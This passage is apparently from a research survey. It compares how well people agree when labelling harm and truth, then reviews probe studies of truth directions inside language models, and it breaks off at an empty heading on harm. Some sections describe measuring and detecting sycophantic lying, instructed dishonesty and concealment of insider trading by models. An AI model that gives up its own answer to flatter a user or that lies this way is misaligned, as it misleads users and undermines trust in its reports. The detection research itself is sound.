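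Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to scales with several points. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale, it can count ratings one point apart as a smaller disagreement than ratings several points apart. *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (2020) follows a common convention for kappa, in which agreement is fair from 0.21, moderate from 0.41 and substantial from 0.61.

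Both coefficients depend on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of items. If each calls half of the items harmful, kappa is 0.80. If each calls 90% of them harmful, kappa falls to 0.44 because chance agreement rises from 50% to 82%.

### Where raters disagree about harm

*PluriHarms* chose its prompts to produce disagreement about harm. It started with 5,692 risky prompts and used a language model to write eleven versions of each, ranging from clearly benign to clearly harmful. For one prompt about illegal gun sales, the versions ranged from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a request for a smuggling guide. An algorithm then selected 150 prompts on varied topics, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels and 2% from the two extremes.

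One hundred Americans rated the harmfulness of all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale, and a question about trafficking children across borders marked 100. Three plainly harmful prompts, included as a check, averaged 92, and three plainly benign ones averaged 6.6. Ratings varied most for prompts between the middle of the scale and fairly near the harmful end. One prompt that divided people was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

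Ratings depended far more on what a prompt asked for than on who rated it. Features of the prompts, such as the kinds of action and the values at stake, accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. People who used social media more or had more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

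These differences could simply mean that some people are stricter than others. A strict rater gives higher ratings to everything, whereas a rater with different norms gives extra weight to particular kinds of content. The researchers looked for such interactions between raters and prompts, and found several:

| Raters who | Gave more or less weight to | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured authority and power over concern for others | Sexual content | +0.036 |
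| Favoured authority and power over concern for others | Harm to children | −0.033 |
| Favoured authority and power over concern for others | Justice and fairness | −0.021 |
| Were more liberal | Harm to children | +0.032 |
| Were older | Psychological harm | −0.026 |
| Considered religion more important | Sexual content | +0.020 |

The effect sizes are in standard deviations of the ratings, for a rater one standard deviation above average on the trait and a prompt one standard deviation above average on the content. The results for sexual content are roughly what Moral Foundations Theory predicts, since it treats authority and purity as concerns separate from harm. But the effects are tiny. A model with prompt features, traits and all the interactions between them explained about 30% of the variation, compared with 27% for prompt features alone.

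Traits like these leave much of the difference between individuals unexplained. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points. The error was about 25 points when they showed it the whole group's average ratings instead. So part of the disagreement is stable within each person, though that part could reflect how strictly people rate rather than which norms they hold. Someone who rates everything 15 points higher than others do is easier to predict from their own ratings than from the group's average, even if they share everyone else's norms.

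### Culture and safety ratings

All the raters in *PluriHarms* lived in the United States. To study cultural differences, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded both the demographics of raters and where they came from. Only eight qualified, out of 1,062 candidate records. The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and other subjects. They then fitted a model of this form to each dataset:

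rating = overall average + strictness of the rater + harmfulness of the item + leftover variation.

Adding raters' cultural zones improved the model of their safety ratings in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and, where they knew it, ethnicity. On average, however, the zones accounted for only about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters, so people from the same zone still differed a great deal.

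In this model, belonging to a zone can only raise or lower all of a person's ratings together, so the model cannot show whether cultures object to different things. In a further analysis, Saakyan and colleagues looked at individual items. They divided countries into four groups, according to whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival (economic and physical security) or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if most people in exactly one group would probably call it unsafe.

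About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a comment that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. In another dataset, 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected to a message praising Uganda for fighting homosexuality, compared with one of five from secular countries that emphasise survival. The secular, self-expressive group was more lenient in the first case and stricter in the second, so a general difference in strictness can't explain both results, although the two datasets had different raters.

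The 10% figure is a rough estimate. Some groups had only three raters for an item, and two "unsafe" votes were enough for an estimated 69% chance that most of that group would object. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability above 70%, only about 3% of items qualified. But their definition excludes items that divide the four groups evenly, which would also be cultural disagreements.

### Fact-checkers' verdicts

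At first glance, professional fact-checkers seem to disagree fairly often. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact and found 749 Snopes claims with a match on PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of these (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

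| Reason for the different ratings | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | "Miscaptioned" or "Scam" |
| The sites focused on different parts of the story | 59 | Congress had not raised its own pay by 21%, but office budgets had gone up |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 | Five people died in the 2021 Capitol riot, or only one died that day |
| One site checked the claim earlier | 13 | Snopes called a rumour unproven, and PolitiFact called it false three days later |
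| The sites contradicted each other | 1 | See below |

The single contradiction concerned the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact both knew his exact words but disagreed about the claim that he was referring to illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated it mostly false.

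One contradiction in 749 is very few, but the count depends on how the researchers classified the other cases. For example, both sites may agree that office budgets rose but disagree about whether that makes a claim about pay mostly false rather than false. This is arguably a disagreement about how much truth a claim needs. The percentages also don't allow for chance. Snopes rated about 29% of its claims true or mostly true, and PolitiFact about 11%. If each site had put claims in that group at random at these rates, they would have agreed about two-thirds of the time on whether a claim belonged there. The detailed reading of the differences is therefore better evidence of agreement than the percentages.

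Other comparisons also show high agreement about whether a claim is true and less about how true it is. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and The Washington Post's ratings of statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed almost completely about whether the statements were true, but only moderately about how deceptive they were. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the Post's Fact Checker agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False". Raters therefore disagree about the middle of the truth scale, as they do about the middle of the harm scale in *PluriHarms*.

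*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement about truth. Specialists with fact-checking experience judged whether the evidence supported about 300 claims from AI answers about the news, and their alpha was only 0.39. The reasons they gave showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim, for example, was that most countries openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts can know of the same speeches and still disagree about whether they justify "most".

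Truth is much easier to judge when everyone uses the same evidence. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to Japanese questions about misleading information. Annotators judged each claim as of a stated date, using only web pages from an approved list. Two more people then judged 50 of the claims, using the same passages as the original annotators, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of those claims. The date matters because 46% of the questions, such as whether a particular headset has a Formula 1 app, have answers that can change.

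### Why the scores are hard to compare

The choice of items favours agreement on truth. Fact-checkers look for claims they can check and ignore most opinions and vague remarks. Lim found that both organisations had checked only one statement in ten, so little is known about how they would have rated the rest. Niwa and colleagues instead used whatever claims the AI answers contained. The annotators found too little evidence to settle 29% of these, and 9% were opinions or other statements that nobody could check. Researchers on harm, by contrast, often seek out disputed cases, as in *PluriHarms*.

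Agreement scores can differ greatly when the items or instructions change. *Two-Stage Classifier for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection Using BERT* (2022) covers claims about the pandemic in Indonesian tweets. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated AI responses for harm on a five-point scale. In *MOMENTA* (2021), annotators rated the harmfulness of two sets of memes, discussed their disagreements and rated the memes again. In *HarmPot* (2024), annotators rated how much harm social media posts could cause offline, before and after the researchers simplified the categories and clarified the guidelines.

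| What people judged | Source | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of claims about COVID-19 | *Two-Stage Classifier for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection Using BERT* | 0.85 |
| Truth of claims in AI answers about the news | Wilde and colleagues | 0.39 |
| Harm in Arabic prompts | *SalamahBench* | 0.82 |
| Harm in AI responses | *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | 0.80 |
| Harm in memes | *MOMENTA* | 0.24 and 0.27 before discussion, 0.70 and 0.71 after |
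| Potential harm of social media posts | *HarmPot* | 0.25 before revision, 0.53 after |

The ranges of agreement scores for truth and harm overlap almost completely, so one could easily pick two studies to support either conclusion. The high scores also have explanations largely unrelated to truth or harm. In the Indonesian project, for example, most annotators were unsure about another 237 tweets. Some of the AI responses were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise as harmless.

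Alpha also depends on how common each rating is. Wilde and colleagues made sure that 20% of the claims in their test were unsupported. If the experts rejected about that share, an alpha of 0.39 means that they agreed on roughly 80% of the claims. The same percentage of agreement on an evenly split set would give an alpha of about 0.61, close to many of the scores for harm.

The jumps in agreement in *MOMENTA* and *HarmPot* suggest that vague instructions cause much of the disagreement about harm. But agreement after discussion does not show that harm has a single norm, because people with different norms can agree to use one of them for the task. In Wilde and colleagues' work on political neutrality, experts used a detailed flowchart to decide whether AI answers were neutral and reached an alpha of 0.72, far above their score for truth. Neutrality is plainly a matter of norms, and the researchers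 accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. The flowchart produced agreement by settling in advance which norms the experts would use.

### Facts, thresholds and norms

People can disagree about a label for at least three reasons. In the earlier example of a request for a former colleague's home address, two annotators may disagree about a fact, such as how likely the user is to stalk the colleague. They may agree that the chance is 5% but disagree about the threshold, that is, whether 5% is high enough to label the request harmful. Or they may disagree about a norm, because one of them considers it harmful to reveal the address even if nothing happens afterwards. Only disagreement about a norm directly supports the claim that harm has several criteria.

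To separate these causes of disagreement, researchers can first give everyone the same facts, as Niwa and colleagues did for truth. If people still disagree, their rankings can help distinguish thresholds from norms. Suppose one rater scores three requests 80, 50 and 20, while another scores them 60, 30 and 10. With a cut-off at 40, they disagree about the middle request but rank all three in the same order, so they may differ only in strictness. If the second rater had scored them 10, 30 and 60, changing the cut-off would not reconcile their rankings.

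In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts about disability. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, so they seem to have applied different thresholds. Averages can hide disagreement about particular cases, however. When annotators judged whether AI answers were harmful, agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, but kappa was only 0.09 for pity. The annotators may agree that pity is a milder harm than violence without agreeing about which answers are pitying.

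In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were between neighbouring points on a five-point scale. This also suggests different thresholds, though a small difference in norms could have the same effect. The clearest evidence of different norms comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which traced mental health experts' disagreements about the safety of AI responses to their professional frameworks rather than their demographics. The interactions in *PluriHarms* and the opposite reactions to the comments about the Church and Uganda are weaker evidence, since raters may also have disagreed about the likely consequences.

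Some disagreements are misunderstandings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes annotators who judged a whole conversation instead of only the AI's reply, as the task required. Others considered it unsafe for the AI to deflect a question, and the guidelines did not settle whether that was acceptable. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate AI-generated images. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint, which some people took for blood. They could have called the image violent even if they shared every norm of harm with the other raters.

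Known disagreements about truth are mostly over thresholds, evidence and the meaning of words. Norms also play a part, because someone has to decide how to treat doubtful claims. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to answer "false" only if clear evidence contradicted a claim, and otherwise "true". A stricter editor could have reversed this rule and changed many labels without disputing any facts. But this norm concerns the burden of proof and applies in the same way to claims about missiles and claims about taxes, whereas norms of harm, such as privacy and propriety, differ in what they prohibit.

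### The same people judging truth and harm

A fairer comparison would have the same people judge the truth and the harmfulness of the same items. *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* comes close. Annotators decided whether tweets contained a factual claim and, if so, whether the claim was false and whether the tweet was harmful to society. Their agreement (kappa) was above 0.9 on whether there was a factual claim, but mostly between 0.4 and 0.5 on the more subjective questions, which seem to include both falsehood and harm. So they apparently agreed no more about truth than about harm. However, they could answer that a tweet "probably" contained no false information, which suggests that they were giving an impression rather than checking the facts thoroughly.

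*Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) compares agreement on factual correction with agreement on other qualities of replies to hateful misinformation. Raters agreed most about how well a reply corrected the facts, but kappa was still only 0.35. When the researchers merged neighbouring points on the scale, agreement rose for nearly every quality except factual correction. Much of the disagreement about the other qualities was therefore about degree, and the higher agreement on factual correction depended partly on how finely the scale was divided.

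Wang and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. In answering the second question, raters were predicting other people's opinions, and could be correct or mistaken, although the researchers describe the two answers as harm to oneself and harm to others. Every group gave higher ratings on the second question. On a scale from 0 to 4, the gap was 0.36 for men and 0.22 for women, and 0.34 for White raters and 0.14 for Black raters. The difference between men and women hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 images that were sexual or about gender, so any greater sensitivity among women to images that sexualised women seems to explain little of it.

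Agreement was also higher on the second question (0.66 compared with 0.57, where higher means more agreement), but the researchers' own text states the reverse, so this result needs checking. Annotators agreed less on comments that mentioned care or purity, while mentions of fairness, loyalty or authority made no significant difference. If the scores are right, people know fairly well what others consider harmful even when their own judgements differ. Developers could then get more consistent labels by asking annotators to predict the majority's opinion, but the labels would record what most people object to, even when a minority has good reason to disagree.

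## Measurements of truth inside language models

If truth has one criterion and a model's internal structure reflects it, a probe that separates true from false statements about cities should also work on statements about chemistry, arithmetic and fiction. Researchers test this by training a probe on one kind of statement and measuring its AUROC on another. The score should stay high if the two kinds share a truth direction and fall to chance (0.5) if their directions are unrelated. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

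### From one direction to two

Marks and Tegmark made the early case for a single truth direction. To find where a model stores information about whether a statement is true, they asked LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, to label the claim that Chicago is in Canada as true or false. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacements at the end of the statement, several words after the city's name, shifted the label from false towards true. The activations there seem to summarise the whole statement.

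Probes on these activations also worked on topics very different from those they were trained on. In the larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers labelled more than 95% of Spanish translations correctly. In the 13B model, adding a direction learned from statements about cities closed 85% of the gap between its answers for false translations and its answers for true ones. The likelihood of the text does not explain these results. The most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false, and probes for likely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

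In the 13B model, however, the direction for statements about cities and the direction for their negations were opposed in early layers, at right angles in slightly later layers, and aligned in layers after that.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this pattern with two directions. They approximated the activation of a statement on a given topic as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

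Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for statements with "not". The general direction t_G always points from false to true, while t_P reverses when the statement contains "not". The truth direction for affirmative statements is therefore t_G + t_P, and for negated ones it is t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths g and h, the cosine between these two sums is

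(g² − h²) / (g² + h²).

This value is close to −1 if t_P is much longer than t_G, 0 if they are equally long, and close to 1 if t_G is much longer. These cases cover all three arrangements that Marks and Tegmark saw. In Llama 3 8B, t_G alone separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data.

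Adding "not" to a statement leaves the criterion of truth unchanged, so needing a second direction does not imply a second kind of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a feature such as close association could behave like t_P. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

The second direction may also matter mainly in the earlier layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly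 backwards in layers 4 to 10, but correctly in later layers.

More capable models also seem to treat affirmative and negated statements more alike. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in the version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to follow instructions. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend matches what Marks and Tegmark saw in the Llama 2 models. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. These scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes were not creating the truth signal.

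### Different directions for different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets. Four covered general knowledge (some with a passage to read), one covered biology, and two contained arithmetic problems. Another model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers then trained one probe per dataset to predict this judgment from an activation at the end of the answer.

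In Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. But the probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a cosine above 0.7 and worked well on each other's questions. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on large weights, so that the probes give zero weight to most of the activation's 3,584 entries. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of the entries they used.

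Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A weighted sum of the six separate probes did not recover the missing direction, and a classifier built from 16 small networks did no better. When the researchers set the cut-off so that the probe classified only 9% of wrong answers on an unseen task as correct, it classified just 24% of the correct answers as correct.

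The failures of transfer are the best evidence. Cosines of 0.2 or 0.4 are far above chance, so "orthogonal" is too strong a word for them. The sparse probes are also weaker evidence than they look. If several entries carry the same information, the sparsity penalty favors a probe that uses only one of them, so two probes can detect the same signal through different entries.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

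In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile such results. They assembled five kinds of statements: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical claims, facts about fiction (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical verdicts. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

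These probes failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. The researchers compared these replies with those in which the model kept its original answer and the expert agreed with it. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, close to chance. A probe trained on sycophancy itself scored above 0.95, and one trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

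Calling these replies lies assumes that the model still represents its original answer as true. It may instead have taken a professor's opinion as evidence, in which case a good truth probe should not flag the reply. The model gave in less often when it had been confident, which supports this reading. The probe trained on sycophancy shows that the two kinds of reply differ internally, but the difference could reflect disagreement with the user rather than falsehood.

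The other kind of lie is even harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. A probe for literal truth should rank these statements backwards. A probe trained on this dataset scored only 0.28 on ordinary statements, as one would expect if the dataset's labels partly reversed the ordinary ones. This failure is therefore weak evidence about whether factual truth is unified.

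Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, also changed the arrangement of truth directions. In the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before post-training and 0.62 after it. The meaning of "true" had not changed, so the arrangement depends partly on how developers train the model.

### A cosine weighted by the data

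Most pairs of Ying and colleagues' probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, even the definitional and empirical probes that transferred almost perfectly. To explain how nearly perpendicular probes can agree, the researchers used a cosine weighted by the spread of the test data, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probes with weights a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each entry of the activations varies and which entries vary together. The ordinary cosine is the special case in which every entry varies equally and independently.

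Suppose activations have just two independent entries, with variances of 99 and 1. The probes a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) then have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a weighted cosine of (99 − 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.98, because both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first entry, to which they give the same weight. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimated that theirs varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192.

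Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56 in the same data and 0.35 in the work of Azizian and colleagues.

The 0.98 is less surprising than it seems because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The term aᵀΣb is the covariance of those scores, and the terms under the root are their variances. If probe b ranks its own dataset almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow b's will also rank that dataset well. The measure requires a probe trained on labels from the target dataset, so it cannot predict transfer to a kind of statement that nobody has labelled.

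It does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate truth signals. Azizian and colleagues' probes could agree a good deal despite their low cosines, but they also transferred poorly when tested directly, and that result doesn't depend on which cosine is used.

### How far the two studies conflict

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
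|---|---|---|
| What the labels describe | Whether the model's own answer was correct | Mostly whether a supplied statement was true |
| Material | Seven question-answering datasets | Five kinds of statement, plus tests of lying |
| Main model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Main layer | The last | A middle layer |
| Token | Last of the answer | Average over the reply |

The difference in labels is probably the most important. Poulis and colleagues treat the truth of a model's input and the correctness of its output as separate subjects, and Marks and Tegmark excluded question answering from their definition of truth. A model that gets a biology question wrong may have no better answer stored. There is then no reason to expect its activations to mark the answer as false, and a probe has to rely on signs of uncertainty. Those signs could easily differ between a half-remembered fact about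 a protein and a mistake in long division. If they do, Azizian and colleagues found several kinds of uncertainty rather than several kinds of truth.

The two subjects overlap, however. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple factual statements and used it to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were. A probe trained on supplied statements therefore carries over to a model's own output, though far from perfectly. Their statement-trained probes also did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Several of Ying and colleagues' tests of lying, such as concealing insider trading, also used the model's own output, and the probes for the five kinds of truth transferred to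 some of these tests.

The choice of layer may have widened the gap. Ying and colleagues used the layer at which probes transferred best between the five kinds of truth, so their figures are close to a best case. Azizian and colleagues report similar failures three-quarters of the way through the network, so the use of the last layer does not fully explain the failures, but they did not test the middle layers.

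The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Truth signals are largely shared for clear statements that a large model can easily judge, but signals for whether a model has answered a question correctly are much more specific to the task. Running Ying and colleagues' probes on the seven question-answering datasets would test this directly, but neither group did.

### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones

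A probe that works on every domain may not have found anything the domains share. If factual truth uses one entry of the activation and sycophancy uses another, a probe that adds the two entries can work on both. Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven datasets gave about the same results as adding the seven separate probes. They argued that the directions must be almost perpendicular, because overlapping probes would have interfered with one another. But only opposed directions would cancel out. Adding seven copies of the same direction also works, so their result is compatible with both separate directions and a common one.

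Ying and colleagues' erasure experiments are more informative. One used iterative nullspace projection, in which the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. If v is a direction of length 1, removing it replaces each activation x with x − (x·v)v. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. The next four probes, whose directions were all at right angles to one another, also did well on every domain.

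Suppose, for example, that three domains each have a single truth direction, lying along the first, second and third entries of the activation. A joint probe needs a positive weight on all three, such as (1, 1, 1). The next probe must be at right angles to that one, so its three weights sum to zero and at least one is zero or negative, which means it fails on at least one domain. Five successful joint probes in a row are therefore impossible if each domain has only one direction.

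But by the same reasoning, the first round would have removed a single direction common to all domains, so each domain must carry its truth signal in several directions. If each domain has five or more separate directions, a joint probe can combine a new one from each domain in every round. After removing the directions that worked across domains, Ying and colleagues found others that were accurate on one domain and close to guessing on the rest. Iterative projection therefore rules out only the simplest version of the sum.

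Their second experiment comes closer to an answer. It used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers erased one kind of truth at a time and trained new probes. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but some no longer transferred to kinds that their counterparts had handled well before the erasure.

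If a definitional probe works on fiction until the researchers erase logical truth, the transfer must have relied on something that logical claims also used. Wholly separate directions would not allow any transfer. The five kinds of truth therefore share some directions, although no one kind needs them for its own classification. When Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model of overlapping directions to all these results, it gave the most weight to directions that three to six domains shared, and little to directions common to every domain or specific to one.

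Probes trained without sycophantic replies hardly detected them, so the joint probe may still be a sum that includes a separate direction for sycophancy. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be sums of specific ones, which would fit their results from steering Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions. The directions for single domains raised the log ratio of the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and a test with only factual questions favours directions learned from facts.

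### Variation among ordinary facts

The truth signal varies even among facts that nearly every philosopher would judge by correspondence. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied 14 models with fewer than four billion parameters, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's in each pair and took the strongest component of the differences as the truth direction. The table compares this single direction with a full linear probe in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

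| Material | AUROC of single direction | AUROC of full probe |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts, such as capitals | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions | 0.64 | 0.84 |

A single direction is nearly enough to separate true statements from false ones when the model has learned the facts. It does worse on CounterFact, where the model could complete only 32% of a sample of statements, but the full probe also loses accuracy there. The largest gap between the single direction and the full probe, 0.20, appears when the material is mixed. Vicidomini concludes that the truth direction changes with the subject, although the two datasets also differ in sentence form.

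To examine this within CounterFact, Vicidomini computed a separate truth direction for each of 33 relations, including a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer and the continent a place belongs to. These directions differed from one another, but in a similar way in every model. For each pair of models, Vicidomini correlated their tables of cosines between the relations' directions, leaving out relations that either model had learned too little about. All 91 correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.80 after correction for measurement error. The word representations that the models start from had no such arrangement, so the models' layers must build it.

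The 33 directions also have something in common. The strongest component of the table of cosines was between about 3 and 12 times as strong as the next, depending on the model. With 33 directions, it takes little overlap to produce such ratios. If every pair had the same cosine, ratios of 3 and 12 would correspond to cosines of only about 0.05 and 0.25. Real relations form clusters, so these figures are a rough guide. Nobody would say that "true" means something different for manufacturers and for mother tongues, so the variation among the directions must come from how models store and retrieve the facts.

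How a model represents truth also depends on how much work a claim takes to check. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple claims about cities, but much later for arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". It also became readable late for claims that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, even though these were about geography. With only two cities to check, the signal appeared early again, presumably because the model could compare two facts without counting. Probes generalised less well as claims required more steps. Asking the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the truth directions and sometimes improved transfer.

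Probes also depend on how researchers classify statements that are neither true nor false. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 16 models to separate true statements from everything else, including claims about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then retrained the probes with these invented claims counted as true. The activations stayed the same, but the new probes reversed about 5% of the judgements about cities, 12% of those about medical treatments and 41% of those about the meanings of words. In most of the reversals about word meanings, the new probe stopped classifying a real definition as true.

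Relabelling well-known fiction in the same way changed fewer than 10% of judgements in each domain. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Claims about Gotham City or Bikini Bottom form a separate cluster, while invented claims lie close to real ones, both true and false. True and false definitions were also closer together than true and false claims about cities, so the boundary between them was easier to move. These findings are compatible with the good transfer that Ying and colleagues found for fictional truths, because fiction can occupy a separate region while the direction from false to true is the same there as elsewhere.

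Similar cases complicate the idea of a single line from false to true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, reports that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites. Having a third category, for statements that are neither, may partly explain this. If the averages for the three categories formed an equilateral triangle, and each direction separated one category from the other two, the cosine between "is true" and "is false" would be −0.5, whereas exact opposites have a cosine of −1. A model could then have one criterion of truth and still need two dimensions to represent statements that are neither true nor false.

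### From facts to ethics

The transfer of probes between factual and ethical statements looks like the best evidence for a unified truth signal, since a truth pluralist would expect any difference to appear between these two kinds of statement. Ying and colleagues took their ethical items from ETHICS, a dataset of short everyday scenarios. The user describes an act, such as telling a jury the correct information, and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". Probes trained on factual statements could distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones, and probes trained on verdicts could distinguish true factual statements from false ones.

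But almost everyone accepts these verdicts, and the factual statements are just as uncontroversial, so a model that represented only what people generally agree on would produce the same transfer. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their data could not separate truth from common belief, and Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes detect a mixture of the two. Researchers could separate them for facts by testing probes on popular misconceptions. Ethics has no equally simple test, because people don't agree on the correct answer to contested questions such as euthanasia. If a probe scored claims about euthanasia midway between true and false, the model might represent the question as open or public opinion as divided, or the probe might not work on such claims.

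The results also suggest that ethical verdicts have less in common with facts than some other kinds of statement do. In the erasure experiments, definitional, empirical and fictional statements still shared other directions after the researchers removed the ones that covered a wider range of domains.

Even if a truth probe transferred perfectly to moral verdicts, it would detect whether the verdict is true, not whether the act is wrong. "This is wrong", said of perjury, and "This is not wrong", said of honest testimony, are both true, so they belong on the same side of a truth direction even though only one of the acts is wrong. A model could apply one moral norm or twenty to reach such verdicts, and then represent their truth along the same direction as the truth of a sum or a fact about Paris. To find out whether wrongness or harm has its own direction, researchers have to probe the description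 of the act or request, before any verdict appears.

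## Measurements of harm inside language models

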